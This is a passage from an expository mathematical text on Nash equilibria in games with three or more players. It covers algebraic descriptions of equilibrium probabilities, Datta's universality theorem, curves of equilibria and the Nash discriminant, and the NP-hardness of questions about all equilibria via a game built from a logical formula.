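Larger games need no new polynomials. Two groups of players can play separate games side by side, and combining groups of four and five gives every larger number of players except 6, 7 and 11. For these cases, Orzech and Rinard add two players who copy someone else's mixed strategy. Suppose an existing player chooses action 0 with probability t, strictly between 0 and 1, and the newcomers choose it with probabilities a and b. The payoffs are such that

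- the first newcomer gains t − b from action 0
- the second newcomer gains a − t from action 0.

If a were 0, the second newcomer would choose b = 0, and the first would then prefer action 0. If a were 1, the second would choose b = 1, and the first would then prefer action 1. So the first newcomer must mix, which requires b = t. The second then mixes too, which requires a = t. The existing player's payoffs do not depend on the newcomers, so the original equilibrium is unchanged.

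### Writing the number down exactly

Any real algebraic number can be written exactly, without a formula in radicals, by giving a polynomial with integer coefficients and an interval that contains the number but no other root of the polynomial. Even √13 is shorthand for the positive root of z² − 13. Player 4's probability in the four-player game is the root of 5z⁶ − 44z⁵ + 143z⁴ − 163z³ + 85z² − 21z + 2 between 0.3 and 0.4, so seven integers and two fractions specify it exactly.

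We can verify this condition without approximating any root by using a theorem that Jacques Charles François Sturm published in 1835. It uses a sequence that starts with the polynomial and its derivative. Each later term is the remainder, with its sign reversed, from dividing the term two places back by the previous term, and the sequence ends when the remainder is a constant. The number of roots in an interval is the number of sign changes along the sequence at the left end minus the number at the right end. For player 4's polynomial there are four sign changes at 0.3, three at 0.4 and two at 0.5, so each of the two intervals contains one root.

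Computers can work with such descriptions using exact arithmetic. For example, they can determine whether player 4's probability is above or below 1/3. The polynomial is positive at 0.3 and equals −1/729 at 1/3, so the root lies between these two points and the probability is below 1/3. This comparison takes a single evaluation, whereas a finite number of binary digits might not be enough to decide it. Repeatedly halving the interval and checking the sign at the midpoint gives as many digits as anyone needs.

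Player 4 can also use these digits to play the strategy exactly with a fair coin. The player tosses the coin repeatedly, reads each result as a binary digit and compares it with the corresponding digit of the probability. The player stops at the first difference and chooses action 0 if the coin gave the smaller digit. Each toss ends the comparison with probability 1/2, so this takes two tosses on average, although no fixed number is always enough.

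An equilibrium contains several probabilities, and describing each by its own polynomial and interval hides how they are related. It is often better to compute all of them from one common root. In the three-player game, let t be the root of t² + 3t − 1 between 0 and 1. Then

x₁ = (2 − t)/3, x₂ = (5 + t)/9, x₃ = t.

We can now check the equilibrium without square roots or decimals, using only t² = 1 − 3t. For player 3, 3x₁x₂ = (2 − t)(5 + t)/9 = (10 − 3t − t²)/9, which equals 1. For player 1, x₂(2 − x₃) is the same product, so it also equals 1. For player 2, (1 − x₁)(1 − x₃) = (1 − t²)/3 = t, as required.

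Nash used the same idea in the poker game by writing three of the probabilities as fractions in α. The method is more useful when a game has several equilibria, because each root of the common polynomial gives one complete candidate equilibrium. With separate polynomials, we would have to work out which players' roots belong together.

Jeronimo, Perrucci and Sabia, in *A parametric representation of totally mixed Nash equilibria*, compute descriptions of this kind, called geometric resolutions, for games with any number of players and strategies. A geometric resolution consists of a polynomial p and, for each probability, another polynomial w. If η is a root of p, the corresponding probability is w(η)/p′(η), where p′ is the derivative of p. The roots of p give all solutions of the indifference equations, including complex ones and ones with negative coordinates, so one still has to select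 the roots for which every probability is positive.

### How large the polynomials become

The degree of the common polynomial is the number of complex solutions of the indifference equations. For generic payoffs, Jeronimo and colleagues count these with the same formula that gives the maximum number of totally mixed equilibria. With two strategies per player, it counts the ways to rearrange the players so that none stays in place. Orzech and Rinard's games remain somewhat below this limit from four players on:

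| Players | Payoffs in the table | Largest possible degree | Degree in the example | Digits in the longest coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | 24 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **4** | 64 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| **5** | 160 | 44 | 26 | 14 |

In the four-player game, player 3's indifference equation does not contain x₂. This rules out three of the nine rearrangements, which leaves exactly six.

The last column refers to separate polynomials for each player. Orzech and Rinard also express the other four probabilities of the five-player game as polynomials in x₅, and some of the coefficients have more than 100 digits.

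The degree can also grow quickly when the number of players is fixed. For three players, the formula gives a degree of 2 with two strategies each, 10 with three, 56 with four and 346 with five. With ten strategies each, the table has 3,000 payoffs and the degree can reach 5,280,932. Each additional strategy eventually multiplies the degree by almost eight, while the table grows only cubically. An exact description of a single equilibrium can therefore be exponentially longer than the game. General bounds on polynomial systems guarantee that some equilibrium has a description of at most exponential length.

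Jeronimo and colleagues reduce the amount of computation they need by storing many polynomials as straight-line programs, which are lists of arithmetic instructions that compute a polynomial's value. For example, such a program can compute z¹⁰²⁴ in ten instructions by squaring repeatedly, starting from z. Repeated squaring inside a game can make a probability extremely small.

### Probabilities that need exponentially many digits

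Let two players play matching pennies, and call heads action 0. Both choose it with probability 1/2. Now add a second pair of players, Ann and Bob, with the following payoffs:

- Ann gets 1 for action 0 if both members of the first pair chose action 0, and 1 for action 1 if Bob chose action 0.
- Bob gets 1 for action 0 if Ann chose action 0, and 1 for action 1 if both members of the first pair chose action 0.

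All their other payoffs are 0. If Ann and Bob, the first pair, choose action 0 with probabilities a and b, Ann gains 1/4 − b from action 0 and Bob gains a − 1/4. These are the gains in the copying game with t = 1/4, so a = b = 1/4 in equilibrium.

A third pair can copy the second. The probability that Ann and Bob both choose action 0 is 1/16, so each member of the third pair chooses it with probability 1/16. Each new pair's probability is the square of the previous pair's, which gives 2⁻¹, 2⁻², 2⁻⁴, 2⁻⁸ and so on. After n squarings the probability is 2 to the power −2ⁿ. Each pair's payoffs depend only on its own members and the previous pair, so these probabilities give the game's only equilibrium.

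After ten squarings, the probability has 1,024 binary digits after the point, and after twenty it has more than a million. This difficulty arises even though all the probabilities are rational. Describing the probability as the root of a polynomial does not help. After n squarings the polynomial has degree one, but its leading coefficient is 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which takes about as many digits to write. The instruction to start with 1/2 and square it n times is a short and exact description.

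However, this game's payoff table is far longer than its probabilities. Ten squarings require 22 players, which gives a table of more than 92 million payoffs. To compare the number of digits fairly with the size of the game, we need a game that squares n times with only a few players.

Etessami and Yannakakis construct such games with three players. They begin with an arithmetic circuit, a list of additions, subtractions and multiplications that starts from 0 and 1. Separating positive from negative parts gives them a circuit without subtraction. A circuit of depth d can produce integers with exponentially many digits in d, but all of them are smaller than 2 to the power 2ᵈ. They therefore compute t, which is 2 to the power −2ᵈ, by starting from 1/2 and squaring d times, and multiply every number in the circuit by t so that all the values lie between 0 and 1. They encode this circuit in a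 ten-player game and then in a three-player game. The three-player game has a unique equilibrium, in which every player uses every strategy and the probabilities of two chosen strategies are proportional to the two outputs of the circuit.

The size of the game is polynomial in the size of the circuit, so a three-player game can have equilibrium probabilities that need exponentially many binary digits. This is impossible with two players. Hadamard's bound implies that every positive equilibrium probability in a nondegenerate two-player game with ten strategies per player and ten-bit payoffs is at least 2⁻¹¹⁰.

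The supports also lose their value as a certificate. Yannakakis notes that with three or more players, knowing them "does not help us much". In the games that Etessami and Yannakakis construct, the supports are known in advance because they contain every strategy. Yet they prove that telling whether a particular strategy in such a game has a probability close to 0 or close to 1 is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots of integers, √d₁ + … + √dₙ, is at most a given integer k. When they wrote, it had been an open question since the 1970s whether that comparison always has a short certificate.

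## Three-player games whose equilibria form curves and other shapes

The games with irrational or tiny probabilities each had a single equilibrium. A three-player game can also have infinitely many equilibria and, unlike those of a bimatrix game, these need not form flat-sided pieces.

Suppose player 1 has two actions and gets 0 whatever anybody does. Players 2 and 3 can each stay out, which pays 0, or join. Joining pays 3 if the other two players both choose their first action and −1 otherwise. For players 2 and 3, the first action is joining. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the probabilities of the first actions. Player 2 expects 3x₁x₃ − (1 − x₁x₃) from joining. With the same calculation for player 3, the gains from the first action are

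- player 1: 0
- player 2: 4x₁x₃ − 1
- player 3: 4x₁x₂ − 1.

If all three players mix, both expressions must be zero, so x₂ = x₃ = 1/(4x₁). This is below 1 only if x₁ is above 1/4. The totally mixed equilibria therefore form a curve, with one equilibrium for every x₁ between 1/4 and 1.

In other equilibria, some players use pure strategies. If player 2 stays out, player 3 would lose 1 by joining, so player 3 stays out too. Player 1 is indifferent, so the points with x₂ = x₃ = 0 form a segment of equilibria, with x₁ running from 0 to 1. If player 2 joins for certain, x₁x₃ must be at least 1/4. This requires x₁ ≥ 1/4, and player 3 must then join for certain as well. This gives a second segment, with x₂ = x₃ = 1 and x₁ running from 1/4 to 1. If player 2 mixes, x₁x₃ = 1/4. Player 3 could then join for certain only if x₁ = 1/4, but player 3's gain from joining would be x₂ − 1, which is negative.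 So player 3 mixes too, and the equilibrium lies on the curve, which now includes its endpoint (1, 1/4, 1/4). The other endpoint, (1/4, 1, 1), lies on the upper segment. The set of equilibria therefore has two components: the lower segment, and the curve joined to the upper segment.

The points (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) and (1, 1/4, 1/4) are on the curve. Their midpoint, (3/4, 3/8, 3/8), is not an equilibrium, because players 2 and 3 would each gain 1/8 by joining. Points between any other two points of the curve also fail to be equilibria, so the curve contains no line segment. A finite list of corners, which is enough to describe the equilibria of any bimatrix game, could therefore describe only finitely many points of this curve. The formula x₂ = x₃ = 1/(4x₁), with the range of x₁, gives all of them.

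In some three-player games the totally mixed equilibria lie on a straight line. Chin, Parthasarathy and Raghavan published one in 1974. Abo, Portakal and Sodomaco (2025), in *A Vector Bundle Approach to Nash Equilibria*, construct another, in which the gains from the first action are

- player 1: (3 − 5x₂)(9x₃ − 5)
- player 2: (1 − 2x₁)(5x₃ − 3)
- player 3: (1 − 2x₁) + (3 − x₁)(3 − 5x₂).

If x₁ = 1/2 and x₂ = 3/5, all three gains are zero for every x₃. Only player 3's probability changes along the line, so the line's two ends describe it completely.

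### Datta's universality theorem

Datta (2003) proved in *Universality of Nash Equilibria* that every real algebraic variety, meaning the set of real solutions to a system of polynomial equations, is isomorphic to the set of totally mixed equilibria of some three-player game. Every such variety is also isomorphic to the corresponding set for some game with more players but only two strategies each.

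We can follow the construction with two strategies per player for the circle

(x − 1/2)² + (y − 1/2)² = 1/16.

The unknowns x and y are the probabilities that players X and Y choose their first actions. The circle lies in the interior of the unit square, so both probabilities are strictly between 0 and 1.

We now want some player to be indifferent exactly when (x, y) is on the circle. A player's gain from playing the first action instead of the second can be any polynomial in the other players' probabilities in which no probability has a power above 1. To obtain a given polynomial of this kind, we set every payoff from the second action to 0. For each combination of the others' pure actions, we set the payoff from the first action to the value of the polynomial at the corresponding zeros and ones. The expected payoff from the first action then equals the polynomial.

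The equation of the circle contains x² and y², which are not allowed. We therefore add players X′ and Y′, whose probabilities x′ and y′ must equal x and y, and write xx′ and yy′ for the squares. A fifth player, Z, enforces the equation of the circle itself. Each equation has to go to a player whose own probability does not appear in it:

| Player | Probability of first action | Gain from first action | Condition for indifference |
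|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | x | y − y′ | y′ = y |
| **Y** | y | x − x′ | x′ = x |
| **X′** | x′ | 2z − 1 | z = 1/2 |
| **Y′** | y′ | 0 | none |
| **Z** | z | 16xx′ + 16yy′ − 16x − 16y + 7 | (x, y) is on the circle |

The totally mixed equilibria are exactly the points (x, y, x, y, 1/2) with (x, y) on the circle. Player X's indifference imposes an equation on y, and player Y's imposes one on x. Every player must be indifferent in a totally mixed equilibrium, so it doesn't matter which player's indifference imposes which equation.

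Adding a player with probability x″ = xx′ gives x³ as the product xx″, and further players give higher powers in the same way. Datta uses Philip Hall's marriage theorem to show that the equations can be distributed among the players so that no player's gain depends on their own probability. The number of players is the sum of the highest powers of the unknowns plus the number of equations, which is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 for the circle.

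With only three players, the extra strategies do the work of the extra players. Player 1's probabilities represent the unknowns, and player 2's store intermediate results. Player 3's indifference equations connect them, since each can contain products of one probability of player 1 and one of player 2. This is enough to evaluate any polynomial by Horner's rule, which alternates multiplications and additions:

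c₃a³ + c₂a² + c₁a + c₀ = ((c₃a + c₂)a + c₁)a + c₀.

One equation sets a stored number r₁ equal to c₃a + c₂, another sets r₂ equal to ar₁ + c₁, and the last requires ar₂ + c₀ = 0. The stored numbers may be negative or large, so Datta shifts and rescales them so that they can serve as probabilities. The indifference equations of players 1 and 2 remain available to fix player 3's probabilities. For one equation in two unknowns with powers up to 2, such as the circle's, the general recipe gives the players 3, 8 and 9 strategies respectively.

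For a polynomial of degree d in one unknown, Datta's construction needs only two strategies for player 1 and d/2 + 1, rounded up, for each of the other players. The game has one totally mixed equilibrium for each root between 0 and 1, and in that equilibrium player 1 plays one of the two strategies with probability equal to the root.

### What "isomorphic" preserves

The circle appears in the game without distortion, but a variety that extends to infinity doesn't fit directly because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. Datta therefore first maps it into a cube. She replaces each unknown x with t/(1 − t²), which runs through all real numbers as t runs from −1 to 1, then shifts and rescales t to lie between 0 and 1.

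This squeezing changes lengths, angles and curvature, and it turns an infinite line into a segment without its ends. It can also make rational points irrational. For example, x = 1 becomes t = (√5 − 1)/2. But it preserves the shape up to bending and stretching, so the squeezed set has as many connected pieces and holes as the original, and nearby points stay close together.

Datta's theorem also allows thickening, which means taking the product with a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional space. A circle may become the ring between two circles, so even the dimension can change. This can happen when a system has more equations than unknowns, because the three-player construction then leaves some of player 3's probabilities free. Otherwise no thickening is necessary.

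Up to such changes, equilibria can form a sphere, the surface of a doughnut or a surface with any number of holes. This follows from the theorem that every compact smooth manifold can be represented as a real algebraic variety, which Nash began in 1952 and Alberto Tognoli completed in 1973. An isolated equilibrium can also count more than once. The equations x² − y² = 0 and 2xy = 0 have only the solution x = y = 0, but it counts as two because small changes to the equations can split it into two solutions with the same sign. Datta uses equations like these to obtain isolated equilibria whose topological degree, the counterpart of the index, is any chosen positive integer.

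The theorem doesn't cover equilibria that are not totally mixed. The circle game, for example, has equilibria in which X and Y choose their first action, X′ and Z choose their second, and Y′ plays any strategy. If we start from equations with no real solution, the game has no totally mixed equilibria. It still has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem, so at least one player must leave a strategy unused in it.

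In *Semi-algebraic sets and equilibria of binary games*, Vigeral and Viossat (2016) start from any nonempty, closed and bounded semialgebraic set whose coordinates lie between 0 and 1, and construct a game with two strategies per player. Across all the game's equilibria, the first few players' probabilities form exactly that set, without any stretching. The set may have edges, corners and several separate pieces.

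The idea is easiest to see for the disc inside the circle. Write P(x, y) for the polynomial that is negative inside the circle and positive outside. Pairs of copying players, like those in Orzech and Rinard's games, supply the powers of x and y. The remaining gains are

- player S: P(x, y)
- player U: s
- player X: (1/2 − x′)u
- player Y: (1/2 − y′)u.

If (x, y) lies outside the disc, S chooses the first action, so s = 1, and then U does too, so u = 1. X now wants to raise x if it is below 1/2 and lower it if it is above, so x must be 1/2, and likewise y. But (1/2, 1/2) is the centre of the disc, a contradiction. If (x, y) lies in the disc, s and u can both be 0, which leaves X and Y indifferent. The general formula gives 12 players for this game.

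Vigeral and Viossat avoid distortion by looking only at X and Y. Equilibria of the whole game may share the same x and y but differ in the other players' strategies. The construction also needs a point of the set, chosen in advance, to send X and Y to. Here that point is the centre. Such a point may have irrational coordinates even if the polynomials have integer coefficients, but Vigeral and Viossat can still make all payoffs integers by adding players.

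Yehuda John Levy independently obtained the same result and found that three additional players are enough if they may have more than two actions. Dieter Balkenborg and Dries Vermeulen showed in 2014 that complicated shapes arise even when the players' interests coincide. Every nonempty, connected, closed and bounded semialgebraic set is, up to bending and stretching, a component of the set of equilibria of a game with two actions per player in which all players receive the same payoff, always 0 or 1.

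With two players, the possible pairs of equilibrium payoffs always form a union of finitely many rectangles, some of which may be segments or points. With enough additional players, the equilibrium payoffs of any chosen group of players can form any nonempty, closed and bounded semialgebraic set.

### How rare these games are

Most changes to the payoffs destroy such shapes. In the game where players join or stay out, if player 1 gets a tiny bonus for the first action, then x₁ = 1 and three equilibria remain: (1, 0, 0), (1, 1/4, 1/4) and (1, 1, 1). If the bonus is for the second action instead, then x₁ = 0 and only (0, 0, 0) remains.

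Both numbers are odd. In 1971 Robert Wilson proved that a generic game with any number of players has a finite, odd number of equilibria, and John Harsanyi gave another proof in 1973. As with two players, finiteness comes from comparing the number of equations with the number of free probabilities.

To prove that a generic game has an odd number of equilibria, Harsanyi gave each player's original payoffs weight 1 − t and added t times the sum of the logarithms of that player's own probabilities. At t = 1 only the logarithms matter, and in the unique equilibrium every player mixes evenly. As t falls to 0, the equilibria trace out curves. In a generic game, each equilibrium at t = 0 is the end of exactly one curve, and one of these curves leads back to the even mixture. The parity argument for the Lemke–Howson paths then applies, with the even mixture in place of the artificial equilibrium.

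We can measure how special the curve is by letting player 1 care about the outcome. Let player 1's gain from the first action be

p + qx₂ + rx₃ + sx₂x₃

and leave players 2 and 3 as before. In a totally mixed equilibrium, x₂ and x₃ still have a common value u = 1/(4x₁), and player 1 is indifferent when

p + (q + r)u + su² = 0.

The whole curve remains only if p, q + r and s are all zero, which is three separate conditions. If any of them is nonzero, there are at most two totally mixed equilibria. A double root requires only one condition, (q + r)² = 4ps.

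Abo and colleagues call the set of exceptional games the Nash discriminant. These are the games whose indifference equations have infinitely many solutions or a multiple solution, counting complex solutions and those with negative coordinates. For three players with two strategies each, eliminating two of the probabilities generally leaves a quadratic equation in the third, as in the game with √13. Each coefficient is a sum of products of three payoffs, one from each player, so b² − 4ac has degree 6 in the payoffs. It equals 13 in the game with √13, and the Nash discriminant consists of the games where it is zero.

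Abo and colleagues proved that in larger games, too, a single condition on the payoffs is enough to put a game in the discriminant. They take one game whose indifference equations have only real solutions and another in which two solutions are complex. Along any path of games from the first to the second, two real solutions must meet before becoming complex, and the game where they meet is in the discriminant. The discriminant therefore separates games with different numbers of real solutions. Curves of equilibria occur only in a much smaller part of it.

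In the 2 × 2 × 2 case, these curves come in three basic types:

| Type | Example of totally mixed equilibria | Probabilities that change |
|---|---|---|
| **Line** | x₁ = 1/2, x₂ = 3/5, any x₃ | one |
| **Conic** | x₁ = 1/2, x₃ = (4 − x₂)/(6 − 2x₂) | two |
| **Cubic** | x₂ = (2 − 5x₁)/(6 − 11x₁), x₃ = (2 − 3x₁)/(2 − 2x₁) | all three |

The names refer to the number of solutions on the curve, including complex ones, when we add one more equation that is linear in each probability. There is generally one solution on a line, two on a conic and three on a cubic. The curve x₂ = x₃ = 1/(4x₁) is a cubic. There are three families of lines, depending on whose probability changes, three families of conics and one family of cubics. A curve in any of these seven families requires three independent conditions on the payoffs, as the calculation with p, q, r and s suggests. Curves that break up into several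 pieces require at least four, and surfaces at least seven. A surface arises, for instance, if two of the three players are always indifferent.

Two-player games in which both players have d strategies are an exception, because their discriminant doesn't form a wall. The indifference equations are linear, so they can't have a double solution, and they normally have exactly one solution. They have infinitely many only if the d − 1 equations for one player's probabilities are linearly dependent, which requires two conditions on the payoffs. With d = 2, for example, an equation ay₁ + by₂ = 0 fails to determine the ratio of y₁ to y₂ only if a and b are both zero. The discriminant therefore has two separate parts, one for each player's equations, and both are too small to be walls.

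Some games lie outside this classification because one player has too many strategies. If that player has more indifference equations than the others have free probabilities, a generic game has no totally mixed equilibria. Abo and colleagues show that the number of conditions a game must satisfy to have one is exactly the number of surplus equations. In a 2 × 2 × 4 game, the player with four strategies has three equations in the other players' two free probabilities, so the game must satisfy one condition.

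Games can also have infinitely many equilibria for reasons that the discriminant doesn't detect. Reinhard Selten's "Horse", a three-player game with successive moves, is in the discriminant because of a double solution that can't represent probabilities, so it has no totally mixed equilibria. Its equilibria still form two line segments. On one segment player 2 never gets to move, and on the other player 3 never does, so that player can have a range of plans in equilibrium, as in the bimatrix game where the row player could stop. Abo and colleagues leave open how to characterise all games with infinitely many equilibria.

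Infinite equilibrium sets are rare partly because the players randomise independently. Portakal and Sendra-Arranz (2024), in *Game Theory of Undirected Graphical Models*, study a different equilibrium concept, in which a graph determines whose choices may depend on each other. If the graph has no edges, the totally mixed equilibria are the usual ones. If it has at least one edge, the equilibrium set of a generic game is either empty or infinite, and similar universality theorems hold for some of these sets.

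### Games with an equilibrium in a chosen place

Datta starts from a shape and constructs one game, while Sodomaco and Weigert (2026), in *Nash Loci*, fix a set of strategy profiles and look for all the games that have a totally mixed equilibrium in that set. They then add limits and allow complex solutions, and call the resulting set of games a Nash locus.

If player 1 uses both actions equally often in a mixed equilibrium of a 2 × 2 × 2 game, then x₁ = 1/2, player 3's indifference equation determines x₂, and player 2's determines x₃. Substituting both into player 1's equation gives a single condition that is linear in each player's payoffs. For x₁ = 0, Sodomaco and Weigert write out the corresponding condition in full, with four terms that are each a product of three payoff differences.

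In general, if no player has too many strategies in the sense above, requiring an equilibrium's probabilities to satisfy a number of independent conditions imposes the same number of independent conditions on the payoffs. Making a particular profile an equilibrium of a 2 × 2 × 2 game takes three linear equations in the payoffs. Making both players use the same mixture in an equilibrium of a 3 × 3 game takes two equations, which rock–paper–scissors satisfies. These equations don't ensure that the probabilities are positive, which requires additional inequalities.

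### Three ways to write the set down

The most direct finite description of a set of equilibria is its system of polynomial inequalities, like the one for matching pennies. In the game with players who join or stay out, player 2's conditions are

x₂(4x₁x₃ − 1) ≥ 0 and (1 − x₂)(4x₁x₃ − 1) ≤ 0.

Player 3's conditions are the same with x₂ and x₃ exchanged, and the probabilities must lie between 0 and 1. We can write the system down almost as quickly as the payoff table. *The GameTheory package for Macaulay2* (Connelly, Galgano and colleagues, 2025) describes software that computes with equilibria in this algebraic form.

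We can easily test a profile with rational probabilities by substituting them into the system. If we want to know whether player 2 can join with probability 1/8 in some equilibrium, we add the equation x₂ = 1/8. We then have to decide whether the longer system has a solution, which is the kind of question that defines the existential theory of the reals. We also have to solve the original system to see that the equilibria have two components and that one of them contains a curve.

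A list with one sample point from each component answers some of these questions. In the example, the list could be (0, 0, 0) and (1/2, 1/2, 1/2). The length of the list is the number of components. If we add x₂ = 1/8 to the system and the new list is empty, no equilibrium has x₂ = 1/8. The points may have irrational coordinates, but we can specify each of those with a polynomial and an interval.

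The two points leave out most of the set's shape. They don't show that the component containing (0, 0, 0) is a segment, or that players 2 and 3 can expect payoffs of up to 3 in the other component. Each new question about the set may require a new computation. For k unknown probabilities and s polynomials of degree at most d, the number of steps known algorithms take is roughly the product sd raised to a power proportional to k, so it grows exponentially with the number of probabilities.

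The geometric resolutions of Jeronimo and colleagues take less computation for some games but describe only finitely many points. For an arbitrary game, their method produces a finite set that contains every isolated totally mixed equilibrium but may give no information about a curve of equilibria. They can detect this problem beforehand by adding an equation that is linear in each player's probabilities, with its coefficients left unspecified. If the indifference equations have finitely many solutions, none of them satisfies the extra equation for most choices of coefficients. If the solutions form a curve, some point on the curve satisfies the extra equation for every choice, though that point may be complex or at infinity.

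A cell decomposition keeps the whole shape. It divides the set into finitely many pieces, each of which is a point or a stretched copy of an open interval, square or higher-dimensional cube. George Collins published a general method in 1975 that treats the unknowns one after the other. Taking x₁ first in the example gives ten cells:

| x₁ | Possible values of x₂ = x₃ | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
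| between 0 and 1/4 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 0, 1 | 2 |
| between 1/4 and 1 | 0, 1/(4x₁), 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0, 1/4, 1 | 3 |

The table shows how many equilibria there are for each x₁ and where that number changes. It also shows which values each coordinate can take. For example, no equilibrium has x₂ = 1/8, because 1/(4x₁) is never below 1/4 in the last two rows. If we also know which cells touch, we can find the components of the set of equilibria.

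The decomposition depends on the order of the unknowns. If we start with x₂ instead, eight cells are enough, because x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 1 each allow a range of values for x₁, while every x₂ from 1/4 up to but not including 1 allows only one. The main drawback of Collins's method is that, in the worst case, the number of cells grows doubly exponentially with the number of unknowns, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. Adding one player or one strategy can therefore turn a feasible computation into an infeasible one.

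For small games, special methods can avoid this. In 2 × 2 × 2 games, the smallest with three players, every curve of totally mixed equilibria consists of pieces on which each probability is either constant or a simple fraction in one of the probabilities, as in the table of lines, conics and cubics. Jahani and von Stengel (2022), in *Automated equilibrium analysis of 2 × 2 × 2 games*, gave the first algorithm that computes all equilibria of these games for arbitrary payoffs, including degenerate cases. Jahani (2024), in *Advanced game theory applications*, bases the algorithm on a detailed study of the surfaces that the players' best responses form. Some larger games have no such formulas. By Datta's theorem, their equilibria can form a squeezed copy of the curve y² = x³ − x, which no pair of fractions of polynomials in one parameter can trace.

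## A game built from a logical formula, and questions about all equilibria

By Nash's theorem, every finite game has an equilibrium. Deciding existence becomes hard only when we ask for something more, such as a second equilibrium, an equilibrium in which the row player gets at least 1, or one that uses a particular strategy. Market designers have reason to ask such questions, because the players may settle on a bad equilibrium even if a good one exists.

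Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel proved in 1989 that several such questions are hard for two-player games. Conitzer and Sandholm (2002), in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, derived most of these results and some new ones from a single construction that turns a logical formula into a game.

### From a formula to a game

The formula's variables can each be true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation, a clause joins literals by "or", and the formula joins clauses by "and". For example,

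(x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂)

is true when exactly one of the two variables is true. The satisfiability problem asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes the whole formula true.

With n variables there are 2ⁿ assignments to try, but checking a given one is easy. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every yes answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem would therefore solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. Whether such an algorithm exists is the open P versus NP question. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that satisfiability is NP-complete.

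In the game for the example, both players have the same nine strategies: the four literals, the two variables, the two clauses and a default strategy f. The game is symmetric, so it is enough to list the row player's payoffs:

| | x₁ | ¬x₁ | x₂ | ¬x₂ | variable or clause | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **x₁** | 1 | −2 | 1 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| **¬x₁** | −2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| **x₂** | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
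| **¬x₂** | 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| **variable 1** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| **variable 2** | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| **x₁ ∨ x₂** | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| **¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| **f** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If both players choose literals, each gets 1 unless the literals contradict each other. A player who chooses a variable gets 2 − n against either of that variable's literals and 2 against any other literal, where n is the number of variables in the formula. A player who chooses a clause gets 2 − n against a literal in that clause and 2 against any other literal.

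If both players choose f, each gets 0 and would get −2 from anything else. This default equilibrium exists whatever the formula is.

The satisfying assignment in which x₁ is true and x₂ is false gives an equilibrium in which both players choose x₁ and ¬x₂ with probability 1/2 each. Each player earns 1. Switching to f would also yield 1, and so would switching to either variable or either clause, since each of these pays 0 or 2 with equal probability. Switching to either of the other two literals would yield −1/2, so no switch helps. The other satisfying assignment gives an equilibrium in the same way.

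If both variables are true, the players mix x₁ and x₂. The clause ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ contains neither of these literals, so playing it gives a payoff of 2, and both players would switch to it. Likewise, players mixing ¬x₁ and ¬x₂ would switch to the clause x₁ ∨ x₂.

The game has three equilibria: the default and one for each satisfying assignment. If we add the clause x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ to the formula, each player gets a tenth strategy, which removes the equilibrium where x₁ is false and x₂ is true. Adding ¬x₁ ∨ x₂ as well makes the formula unsatisfiable, so only the default equilibrium remains.

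### Why nothing else is an equilibrium

Suppose there is an equilibrium other than the default. Neither player always chooses f in it, because the only best response to f is f. Let q be the probability that the column player does not choose f, and let w be the row player's average payoff when neither player chooses f. The row player's other strategies then earn qw − 2(1 − q) on average, while f earns q. The row player uses some of those other strategies, so they must do at least as well as f, which gives

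w ≥ 1 + 2(1 − q)/q.

So w is at least 1, and it can equal 1 only if the column player never chooses f. The same holds with the players exchanged. But when neither player chooses f, their payoffs add up to at most 2, and the sum is 2 only if both players choose literals that do not contradict each other. Both averages must therefore be exactly 1, so neither player ever chooses f, a variable or a clause, and their literals never contradict each other.

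If the column player gave x₁ and ¬x₁ a total probability below 1/2, the row player could earn more than 1 by choosing variable 1. The same is true of x₂ and ¬x₂, so each pair has probability exactly 1/2. If the row player sometimes chooses x₁, the column player never chooses ¬x₁ and so chooses x₁ with probability 1/2. Because the column player chooses x₁, the row player never chooses ¬x₁. The players therefore use the same literal of each variable, and these literals form an assignment. This assignment satisfies the formula, because otherwise a player could earn 2 by choosing a false clause.

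The proof works for any number of variables n, with 1/n in place of 1/2. A formula with n variables and m clauses gives a game with 3n + m + 1 strategies per player, so a computer can write down the payoff table in polynomial time.

### Questions that are hard for two players

The game has a second equilibrium exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The same is true of whether the row player can get at least 1 in some equilibrium, and of whether some equilibrium does not use f. To ask about a particular strategy, we can add a variable z that appears in no clause. Then some equilibrium uses the literal z exactly when the formula is satisfiable. All these questions are therefore NP-hard, even for symmetric games. Conitzer and Sandholm credit Gilboa and Zemel with the result on a second equilibrium and with weaker versions of several others.

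The best equilibrium payoff is no easier to approximate than to compute exactly. It is 1 if the formula is satisfiable and 0 if it is not, so even an estimate accurate to within 0.4 would be enough to decide satisfiability.

For two players, these questions also belong to NP. The supports of a suitable equilibrium are a short proof, because linear programming can recover such an equilibrium from them. A requirement such as "the row player gets at least 1" adds one linear inequality to the program. To prove that a second equilibrium exists, we can write down two extreme equilibria using fractions of polynomial bit length. A bimatrix game with more than one equilibrium always has at least two extreme ones.

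A "no" answer is harder to prove. The list containing only the default equilibrium is complete exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. So if every complete list of equilibria had a short proof of completeness, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof of unsatisfiability. Most complexity theorists doubt that such proofs always exist.

### Counting equilibria

The number of equilibria in the game is the number of satisfying assignments plus 1. Counting satisfying assignments is a standard problem in #P, the class of problems of counting the short proofs of a "yes" answer. Leslie Valiant showed in 1979 that it is among the hardest problems in #P, so counting equilibria is #P-hard. Both counting problems remain #P-hard when the formula has two literals per clause, like the example, even though a polynomial-time algorithm can then determine whether a satisfying assignment exists,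 and hence whether the game has a second equilibrium.

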